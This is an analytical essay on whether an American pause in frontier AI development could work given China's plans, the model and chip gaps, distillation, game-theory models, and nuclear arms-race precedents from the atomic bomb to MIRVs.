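American chip controls aim to keep China behind. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the controls would make the race safer if they left China with no hope of winning, but more dangerous if they left it behind and still in contention. Nobody knows which effect a lead of 12 to 24 months, the one Anthropic hopes for, would have. The researchers caution against using their results as a simple guide to widening or narrowing gaps, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In their model, less enmity never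 increases the danger.

They also find that making a technology safer can raise the overall danger. In one example with low enmity, both countries always deploy their most powerful version if the chance that it causes a disaster is below about 17%. Above about 20%, neither needs to deploy it at all. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore lead both to deploy a technology they would otherwise not have used. Amodei wants to use extra time for alignment research, and this finding is a reason to combine that research with limits on deployment. Once a technology is safe enough that both countries would use it anyway, further safety improvements reduce the danger.

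A leader might also offer the laggard something in return for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Neither side needs an outside enforcer. When the rewards of being first are high, though, the pact works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

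### What the models cannot settle

This mathematics cannot establish how likely a disaster is or how much Xi would mind one. Roussel and colleagues take their 15% from surveys of AI researchers, whose opinions differ widely, and acknowledge that the surveys are uncertain. Someone who starts with 1% can use the same formulas and conclude that racing is rational.

"Pause" also means something weaker in most of these models than in MIRI's draft treaty. A country that pauses in Roussel's model, or keeps to the baseline pace in Abraham's, is only moving more slowly and can still win the race. In the model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, countries delay deployment while research continues. These models are better evidence about a slower, more careful race than about a complete halt to development. They also assume that caution works. If alignment proved too hard to solve in the time gained, pausing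 would be worth less than the models imply.

In the two-country models, each country is a single decision-maker, but American laboratories are racing each other, and a president may care more about the next election than about the next decade. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would leave less room for a stable pause. Abraham and colleagues point out that a country might do better by coming second and learning from the leader. Distillation is an inexpensive way to do this. If following is nearly as good as leading, a country gains less by racing ahead than Bessent supposes.

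### Telling the two games apart

Both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt can end in a race, so the fact that America and China are both building AI as fast as they can doesn't show which game they are in. A country in a prisoner's dilemma races whatever its rival does, while a country in a stag hunt races when it expects its rival to. The games would lead to different behavior only if one country became convinced that the other had stopped, which has never happened.

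Government statements are also weak evidence of which game the countries are in. In either game, each country is better off if the other pauses, so it has a reason to call for restraint whatever it intends to do itself. Trump and Chinese state media therefore had some reason to be suspicious of September's calls for a slowdown. Even a willingness to sign a treaty proves little, because two countries in a prisoner's dilemma would both prefer a mutual pause to a race and would gladly sign a deal that neither could break.

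Restraint is better evidence when it sets back whoever exercises it and no rival has asked for it or matched it. OpenAI's pause in September, which set the company back, suggests that it thought, for a time, that the danger of continuing was worse than falling behind. If a Chinese laboratory held back a strong model for the same reason, or a Chinese ministry ordered it to, that would suggest that people there see a disaster both countries would share. So would spending on safety that officials never advertise. Evidence that laboratories skipped tests whenever nobody was looking would suggest the opposite.

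A conditional pause would test premise 2 directly, though imperfectly. If America stopped for three months and China followed, the premise would be false for at least that kind of pause. If China carried on, it might be in a prisoner's dilemma, or it might have wanted to stop but doubted that America had. Letting Chinese observers check the American halt would make a refusal easier to interpret.

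The payoffs also depend on what each country wants from AI. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, only Washington so far appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence, and it could goad Beijing into joining one. If China's leaders mainly want AI for factories, hospitals and the army, they would gain less than American officials assume from racing ahead during an American pause, and they would give up little under a ban on superintelligence.

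## What China is pursuing with AI and how close it is

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the governance of advanced AI, thinks American officials have misread what China wants. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he argues that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). He adds that the real race to AGI is among mostly American companies (extract in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025).

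He calls the fiction dangerous because it could come true if Beijing starts racing in response. One of his co-authors gives a small example in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. At a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the first line of Trump's AI Action Plan, which announces a race for "global dominance", had made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules.

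The article also describes how American companies have used the story. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a campaign paid for by Andreessen's firm warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

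Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024) that diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, matters more than inventing it first. In an interview reposted as *China vs. USA* (2026), he expects a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades. If he is right, a six-month lead in models would matter little, and so would a six-month pause. He also doubts that China is good at diffusion, citing in *China's AI Implementation Gap* its limited adoption of earlier information technologies and regulatory obstacles. But Ding (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee that his argument concerned economic growth and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. It therefore does little to address fears of a cyberattack next year.

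*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but asks what the United States should lead in. America might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI in more factories and hospitals. For Bauschard, a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example if China could attack American weapons systems with software that American defenders couldn't detect or counter. Even Anthropic, which wants America well ahead, says that "race" wrongly suggests a finish line.

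These criticisms count mainly against premises 1 and 5, and much less against premise 2, that China will not stop if America does. A country that builds AI to run its factories has no more reason to stop when a rival pauses than one that builds it to dominate the world, and it may still catch up.

### Plans, speeches and money

China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on using the technology across industry. Transformer notes that the plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic change. The Five-Year Plan that Beijing released in March 2026 mentions AGI only to say that China will "explore development paths" for it. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity.

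Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of Beijing's influential advisers did not think AGI was imminent, and that they had found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that concentrating on spreading AI through the economy suits a country with strong industry and plenty of industrial data. Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital than American ones, so relying entirely on ever larger models would make little sense for them.

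Some company heads are more ambitious. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's Eddie Wu described AGI as only a step towards superintelligence. Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that language models will lead to AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, argues that true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world.

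Spending is better evidence than speeches, and for a long time it supported Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford's annual AI Index put American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in the latest year it covered. But Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* mentions reports that Beijing is preparing a five-year, $295 billion programme of AI and data-centre building. That is about $59 billion a year, a fifth of the American private figure, and much more than the state appeared to be planning when Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote. Data centres can serve hospitals as well as train frontier models, so the programme's purpose is unclear from the total.

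A state project to build AGI would have to gather scarce compute in one place, and Transformer found no concerted move to do so. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American frontier companies against dozens of strong Chinese ones. A government trying to reach superintelligence first would be unlikely to divide its chips among so many companies. But many labs working separately can still make fast progress, and a pause would require Beijing to restrain all of them.

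### The army

Chinese military strategists write of "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI is used throughout weapons, intelligence and command. A Chinese defence white paper said in 2019 that it was "on the horizon". Anthropic reports that the strategists see this kind of warfare as a way to catch up with the American military and eventually surpass it, and that the army is already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models for cyberattacks and drone swarms. Anthropic, which wants tighter controls on Chinese laboratories, does not say how many systems the army has bought or how well they work.

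Paul Triolo, a critic of the chip controls, argued in 2025 that all the companies building China's most advanced models were civilian, with little or no connection to the army (The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*). He and Anthropic can both be right, because DeepSeek lets anyone download its models. A military contractor can build one into a drone without DeepSeek's help or knowledge.

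China's army benefits from the civilian laboratories' progress whatever the laboratories intend, so it is only mildly reassuring that they are civilian. A pause on frontier training would eventually deprive both the army and the Pentagon of better models, but would leave them free to adapt the ones they have.

### The gap in models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into a single index of capability. By that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

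Other estimates differ widely. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two or three months, down from 12–14 months. A Mozilla report puts Chinese open-weight models four months behind (Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). In late November, Ahmed (2026) put the gap at up to nine months and suggested that it was growing again, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

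Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models differ partly because they measure it differently. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that laboratories release models in steps, and a Chinese model rarely scores exactly the same as an earlier American one. Measuring from the release of the American model that scores just below it exaggerates the gap, and measuring from the one just above understates it. The alternative is to draw smooth lines through both countries' scores and compare those.

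Epoch's figures show that the estimated lag can depend on the method used. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on the index. But the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. Unless progress sped up in 2026, eight points would therefore represent a lag of almost seven months.

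Chinese state media prefer to express the gap between American and Chinese AI as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the difference in performance had shrunk to about 3%, the lowest on record. Stanford's index had put it at 2.7% in the spring. These figures are little help in estimating how far behind China is in time without knowing how fast scores are rising, or in judging danger without knowing what the last few points allow a model to do. For example, OpenAI's models went from never breaking into the British test network to always doing so in a single generation.

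All these comparisons also leave out models that the public cannot use. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April, so the true American lead may be larger than the published one. According to Anthropic, Chinese companies have also begun to keep their best models private. This will make the gap harder to measure from outside. Seven months is a reasonable working figure, but it could be off by several months in either direction.

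### The gap in chips

America's lead in compute is much larger. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, according to which Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate from another study that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls further.

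The export controls date from October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. China cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits, and it cannot yet mass-produce the fast memory that AI chips need. Washington has since tightened the rules several times, but it has also relaxed some, as with Nvidia's H200. The rules restrict chip sales but not remote use, so Alibaba and ByteDance can legally train models in South-East Asia on chips they may not import.

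In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that nobody should expect the controls to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. DeepSeek probably had about 50,000 of various kinds, some of them smuggled. But he said a million chips would cost close to $100 billion, and a purchase of that size is much easier to prevent. Chinese executives say the shortage hurts. According to Anthropic, one executive at a large cloud company called the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China "huge, really huge".

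Critics reply that the controls have not worked as intended. Asia Society points out that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed while Washington was tightening the controls. Triolo adds that the controls have cost American suppliers a great deal, led Beijing to restrict exports of critical minerals and pushed Huawei to rebuild the whole chip supply chain in China. Amodei himself expected China to catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, though he thought that would be too late to matter.

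Both sides have a point, because a laboratory needs far less compute to imitate a model than to invent one. The controls seem to limit how many models China can train and how many people can use them more than they limit the quality of its best model. If the United States stopped training frontier models for six months, it would lose most of its lead in models but keep its chips, and it could resume with several times China's computing power.

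### Copying

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, want to know how large the gap would be if America slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into what comes from China's own chips, talent and data and what comes from the United States. The American part includes smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models in Chinese research, but they think distillation deserves most attention, because it may matter a great deal and is relatively easy to stop.

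On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use it to build competing models. It is uncertain how much distillation has narrowed the gap between American and Chinese AI. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that, according to one American official, Washington saw it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" on which the country's laboratories depend.

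If the American official is right, racing is partly self-defeating. An article in Lawfare argues that AI knowledge leaks so quickly that racing ahead often speeds up competitors. The Austrian institute oiip compares the relationship to a rubber band, because open models repeatedly close the gap within months. It thinks the future of the race depends on whether companies can protect their best models from imitation.

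Beijing has started to protect its own technology. In October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The draft would restrict deploying certain models abroad, but not foreigners' access to them over the internet, and it exempts technology that is already public. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the lack of the secrecy and technology controls seen in the nuclear arms race as a reason to doubt that an AI race has begun. The proposal weakens that evidence a little, but it is far milder than nuclear secrecy, and the commerce ministry says most AI technology will stay freely exportable.

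### How long a lead would last

In Bauschard's summary, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. With a lead of seven months, America could stop for seven months and restart level with China, or stop for four and restart three months ahead. This assumes Chinese laboratories would keep up their present speed without new American models to learn from.

A simple model shows what happens if they would not. Measure the gap in months of progress at today's American pace. Let *h* be the speed that Chinese laboratories could manage by their own research, as a share of that pace, and suppose that copying has supplied the rest and kept the gap steady at *L*. Laboratories can copy faster when there is more to copy, so let copying add (1 − *h*) × *G*/*L* to their speed when the gap is *G*. Once America stops, the gap closes at a rate of *h* + (1 − *h*)*G*/*L*, and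 China draws level after

*L* × ln(1/*h*) / (1 − *h*)

months. If America also managed to block all copying on the day it stopped, China would need *L*/*h* months. For a lead of seven months, the results are:

| China's own speed, as a share of America's | Months to draw level if copying continues | Months to draw level if copying stops |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 7 |
| 75% | 8.1 | 9.3 |
| 50% | 9.7 | 14 |
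| 25% | 12.9 | 28 |

China's dependence on American models would extend the time America could pause by less than one might expect, because Chinese laboratories could keep learning from the models that already exist. Most of the benefit would also come late in the pause. If China could match America's pace without copying, America could pause for four months and still restart three months ahead. If China's own pace were half of America's, America could pause for almost five months and keep the same lead while copying continued, or for eight months if copying were blocked. A pause and a crackdown on this copying, known as distillation, therefore work better together, though Beijing would see the combination as further proof of containment.

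The effect on pacing is larger. If American companies slowed to three-quarters of their present speed and China needed no help, China would catch up in 28 months. If China's own speed were only half of America's, the gap would shrink to about three and a half months and stay there, because Chinese laboratories would have less to copy as they got closer. In that case, American companies could maintain a moderate slowdown indefinitely without losing the lead.

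Nobody has measured *h*, and it would not stay constant. Chinese companies that could no longer copy would put more effort into their own research, and as AI does more of that research, their better models would speed it up further. A pause might also leave Nvidia with unsold chips and a stronger motive to lobby for sales to China. All of this would shorten the time America has, so the longer figures in the table are best read as upper limits.

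### What people in China say about slowing down

The Global Times, a tabloid owned by the Communist Party, answered September's calls for a slowdown with a panel of experts who saw no real disagreement between Amodei and Johnson and thought both men wanted to hold China back. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) makes the argument in premise 2 with the countries reversed. It quotes Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, who predicted that no company would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

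The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei asked in his essay for tighter chip controls and action against distillation as well as a slower pace. But none of the experts ruled out an agreement, and Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade academy, called for coordination among the major economies. The foreign ministry also asked for joint development of AI when it warned against "fear-mongering".

In October 2023 Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls on developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control. He and Biden later applied the same principle to nuclear weapons. In 2025 Xi's premier, Li Qiang, announced a plan that called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, officials have worked on a general AI law since 2023, and leading Chinese institutions set up a counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes in February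 2025. Conduct has lagged behind, however. As of 2025, few leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations.

Some Chinese scientists go further than their government. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao and several Chinese colleagues joined Geoffrey Hinton and other foreign researchers in proposing red lines that no AI system should cross. One was that AI should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement addresses much the same danger, so an agreement on that point would have supporters in both countries. It is unclear whether the scientists can persuade Xi. Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that, as he understood it, American delegations had found little Chinese interest in discussing AI safety. He thought only compelling evidence of danger to every country would change this.

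### Follow, match or exploit

If America paused, China could order its own laboratories to stop too. Chinese progress could also stall without such an order, once there were no new American models to copy. Or China could exploit the pause by moving chips and money into frontier training. The plans for AI+ suggest that Chinese companies would instead carry on as before. That seems the most likely outcome if America stopped alone and offered nothing in return, and by the estimates above, China would then catch up in roughly seven to 13 months.

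Beijing could probably follow an American pause. In November 2020 its regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, then set to be the largest in history, two days before trading was due to start. A government that could do that to its most valuable financial technology company could order dozens of laboratories to stop large training runs. It is harder to tell whether Beijing would want to, and a vague American call for restraint won't reveal that. A better test would be to offer a visible American halt tied to some relaxation of the chip controls, which Beijing could not easily dismiss as containment. If it still refused, premise 2 would look much stronger.

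Chinese preparations to exploit a pause would leave evidence. The government would have to move compute from many companies to a few, or direct much of its planned data-centre spending to very large training runs. Neither step would prove hostile intent, but both together would give America good reason to end a conditional pause early.

The crackdown on distillation is already testing how much an American pause would also slow China. Suppose the crackdown makes distillation much harder. If the gap between American and Chinese models then grows towards nine months, Ahmed's upper figure, Chinese laboratories have depended heavily on American models, and America can pause for longer without losing its lead. If the gap stays at about seven months, Chinese laboratories can keep up by themselves, and Amodei's simpler calculation is about right.

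## Past races that were not stopped

The nuclear arms race is the best historical evidence that a pause cannot work between hostile powers. From 1942 on, the United States built the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb, hundreds of long-range missiles and then missiles with several warheads each. Each time, officials argued that a dictatorship would build the weapon first if the United States held back. Sometimes they were right about the rival, but twice they greatly overestimated it, and once they passed up a ban they could have monitored from a distance.

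### The German bomb

Refugee physicists such as Leo Szilard in America and Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in Britain feared that Hitler would have an atomic bomb first, and their warnings helped to start both countries' research. American fears peaked in mid-1942. That June Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no intelligence about Germany and was assuming that German scientists were as capable as his own and had started earlier. His warning also served his aim of speeding up the American project. At about the same time, the Germans decided that a bomb would take an immense effort beyond their resources, and that nobody else was likely to build one either.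 They continued small-scale reactor research.

By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic work was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while any evidence suggested otherwise. The proof came from the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and soldiers that followed the Allied armies across Europe. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, recalled in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* that papers found in Strasbourg in November 1944, eight months before the first American test, showed that Germany had no atomic weapons and lagged far behind even on reactors.

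The mistaken belief that Germany was racing to build an atomic bomb sped up the American project, but work continued after that belief was corrected. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, once it was clear that there was no race. The government had found another target in Japan, which had no bomb. As far as Germany was concerned, America could by then have stopped safely without an agreement, which nobody could have negotiated with Hitler. Evidence that China is not racing towards superintelligence might have as little effect on American companies, which also compete with one another for customers.

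### The Baruch Plan

After the Second World War, only the United States had the atomic bomb, and some of its officials seriously considered giving it up. In March 1946 a State Department committee published the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, had helped to write. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the report proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium mines and run every nuclear plant with a military use, because the committee thought inspections alone would not be enough. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would have a great advantage if the scheme collapsed.

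President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch made it tougher: violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which no member of the Security Council could veto. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet nuclear resources. America would hand over its bombs only at the end, and could keep making them until then.

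The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered a few days later with a plan that reversed the order. All countries would destroy their atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect. At that point, only the United States had any. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

Each plan asked the other side to give up its advantage first. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with: America did not know how far Soviet research had got or how much uranium the country had. Baruch wanted a survey of both before America decided whether to proceed. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since America could have pulled out after the survey while losing little. Soviet leaders also had reason to fear that inspectors would find targets for bombers. Several American generals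 favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and even Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and peace campaigner, wanted America to threaten war. Gromyko's plan was no fairer, because it would have disarmed America without any reliable check on Soviet work.

Baruch spent much of his effort on the Security Council veto, which mattered little. As Wallace pointed out, if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, even with war, whatever the Council decided. By the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. In December ten countries voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

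Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough reasons for the plan to fail. In August 1945 Stalin had committed to building a bomb, and he would not admit foreign inspectors. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. In Washington, many officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. A popular joke held that the Russians could not deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. According to the historian Vince Houghton, American experts thought the Soviet Union would probably not have a bomb before 1953, but it tested one in August 1949.

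This case gives premises 3 and 4 their best support. The Soviet Union, a secretive dictatorship, refused to let anyone check on it, and would have seen any inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States as a threat to its survival. But the American monopoly was also an obstacle, because it is hard to find a fair order of steps when only one side has the weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe think a balanced bargain would have been easier between equals. The United States and China are much closer to equal in AI models, with a gap of perhaps seven months, but not in chips.

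The order of steps could easily become a problem again. If Washington asked to inspect Chinese data centres while American companies kept training models and the chip controls stayed in place, Beijing would be in much the same position as Moscow was. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how researchers have used this history, cites a study arguing that the Soviets refused because they believed the plan would cement American dominance. Chinese state media said much the same about September's calls for a slowdown.

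### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test led some American scientists and officials to demand a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". It would get most of its energy from fusing hydrogen nuclei and could be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran America's nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers for their opinion. On 30 October 1949 the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, advised against an all-out effort to develop the bomb. None of the eight members present supported such an effort, although they thought it had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

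They disagreed about whether American restraint should depend on the Soviet Union. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted America to renounce the weapon unconditionally. They argued that if the Soviet Union built one and used it, America could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the President to invite all nations to pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because a country would have to explode a weapon to be sure its design worked, and other countries would very probably detect the explosion. American instruments had just detected the first Soviet atomic test.

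On 31 January 1950, Truman decided in a seven-minute meeting to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. He asked, "Can the Russians do it?" His advisers nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. McGeorge Bundy, who later served as John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, recounts the meeting in The New York Review of Books. Bundy thinks Truman was right that America should not hold back alone, which was the question put to him. But nobody had offered Truman the alternative of a mutual ban on testing hydrogen bombs, and Bundy thinks just one more discussion could have led from Fermi and Rabi's proposal to that idea.

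Bundy partly blames secrecy. Truman wanted to decide before a public debate could begin, and even George Kennan, who was advising the Secretary of State on the question, did not know how many atomic bombs America had. The Baruch Plan's insistence on airtight control, which had already helped to prevent one agreement, also discouraged officials from considering a simpler one. Oppenheimer warned Kennan that any arms-control plan less binding than the existing American one would cause too much argument within the government to be ready in time.

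Another opportunity came in 1952, when a State Department panel under Oppenheimer proposed postponing the first test of a hydrogen device, which was due just before the presidential election. A delay would have left the decision to the next president and allowed time to offer Moscow a test ban. Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American science during the war, urged the Secretary of State to postpone the test. Edward Teller, the physicist who had campaigned longest for the weapon, had pressed for the test (Hirsch and Mathews, *The H-Bomb*, 2025). The government went ahead, and the device, code-named Mike, exploded in the Marshall Islands on 1 November with the force of ten million tons of TNT.

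The Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device in August 1953. It was much weaker than the American Mike device, and Soviet scientists did not match the American design until November 1955. In March 1954, America tested a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could drop, according to Time's *The H-Bomb Delay*.

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin and his police chief, Lavrenty Beria, from building it. He thought they would have taken an American halt for a trick or a sign of weakness and exploited it as soon as they could. His judgement deserves considerable weight because he knew the programme from the inside and had no wish to flatter Stalin. Bessent and Johnson say something similar about China.

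Herbert York, a physicist who had run an American weapons laboratory, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that Oppenheimer's committee had been right to favour restraint. According to Bundy, York's comparison of the American and Soviet programmes showed that even if America had done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test, it would have had time to catch up, and its much larger stock of atomic bombs would have protected it meanwhile. Bundy accepts this as a technical argument but thinks that no president could have survived the political damage of waiting.

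Sakharov and York may both have been right. Stalin could have tried to exploit an American halt and still gained little by it. If so, proposing a test ban was worthwhile even with a poor chance of success, because a refusal would have done America almost no harm. Sakharov's judgement applies to Stalin and Beria, and Stalin died in March 1953, four months after the Mike test. His successors signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty ten years later. No one knows whether they would have agreed to stop before either country had a hydrogen bomb, because the United States never proposed it.

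### The missile gap

In August 1957, the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to America in about half an hour. Two months later, it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then claimed to be mass-producing the missiles. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap" that would soon leave their country open to attack, and Kennedy made it an issue in the 1960 election.

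*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA-published history by Bird and Bird, compares the forecasts of Soviet missile strength that each part of the American government made in 1960. In 1961, satellite photographs allowed the intelligence agencies to cut their figures sharply in *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61*. According to a later estimate in the State Department's published records, the Soviet Union deployed four first-generation launchers.

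| Estimate | Soviet ICBM force in mid-to-late 1961 |
|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | about 200 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | about 50 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | about 50 |
| Other intelligence agencies, September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Later estimate | 4, not counting the test range |

The United States was ahead in missiles by 1961 and probably from 1959. Bird and Bird attribute the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was ahead partly to Soviet secrecy and Khrushchev's bluffing, and partly to American interests. The Air Force, which made the highest estimates, stood to receive more money if the Soviet Union was thought to have more missiles. Opposition politicians used leaked figures against President Dwight Eisenhower. Eisenhower had also suspended spy flights for 16 months because of Soviet protests and hopes for arms control, which made better information hard to get. The first fully successful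 spy satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs than all 24 spy flights combined.

By then, the fear had already led Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic attack programmes after Sputnik. Khrushchev meant his boasts to make the Soviet Union look strong, but they helped to provoke an American build-up that left it further behind.

In September 1961, the Air Force still defended its higher estimate of Soviet missile strength, partly by arguing that Moscow's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". It was treating hostility as evidence of strength. American officials make a similar leap when they infer from the nature of the Communist Party that China must be racing to build superintelligence.

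A one-party state makes such mistakes more likely, because its secrecy prevents it from showing that it is weaker than its rivals fear. China's AI companies have been less secretive than the Soviet army, since anyone can download and test many of their models. As the companies keep more of their best models private, American officials will have to rely more on guesswork. They could overestimate China's progress or underestimate it, as they did the Soviet Union's when they expected its first atomic bomb four years later than it came.

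### Missiles with several warheads

In August 1968 the United States began testing MIRVs, or multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, which let one missile send warheads to several targets. The official purpose was to overwhelm the missile defences the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. But one accurate missile with several warheads could also destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, so in a crisis each side would have a reason to fire first.

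In June 1969 Gerard Smith, who headed the American arms control agency, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union "stop where we are" by freezing their missile numbers and banning both MIRVs and missile defences. According to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), the timing mattered because officials believed that satellites and radar could monitor a halt to testing without inspectors entering the Soviet Union. Once either side had tested MIRVs enough to deploy them, the other could count warheads only by inspecting missiles on site, which Moscow would not allow.

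President Richard Nixon forbade Smith to present the plan. He and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, saw MIRVs as a way to preserve America's technological lead. The Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution calling on both countries to suspend deployment of new strategic weapons. In 1970 the White House therefore offered Moscow a ban on MIRVs, but only with on-site inspections that it expected Moscow to reject. Michael Krepon, an arms-control expert, writes in Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) that the conditions also covered Soviet anti-aircraft missiles and required Moscow to dismantle early-warning radars. The Soviet counter-offer, also self-serving, would have banned production and deployment but allowed testing, so that Soviet engineers could catch up.

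The SALT I agreement of May 1972 therefore limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads each missile could carry. American briefing notes from that month, *Special SALT Brief* (1972), presented this as an advantage, because America was stopping part of the Soviet build-up "while we continue our own programs". The ABM Treaty, signed at the same time, limited missile defences and so removed the official reason for MIRVs. Krepon notes in Arms Control Wonk (2016) that the race continued without a pause.

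Kissinger's deputy calculated that SALT I left America with about 5,900 warheads on its missiles and the Soviet Union with 3,700. The Soviet Union began to deploy its own MIRVs in 1974, and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. SALT I had allowed it about 1,600 land-based missiles against America's 1,054. That had seemed a harmless concession while each Soviet missile carried one warhead. Kissinger later wrote in Time's *The Detente Dilemma* that Soviet MIRVs could have put America's land-based missiles at risk by the early 1980s.

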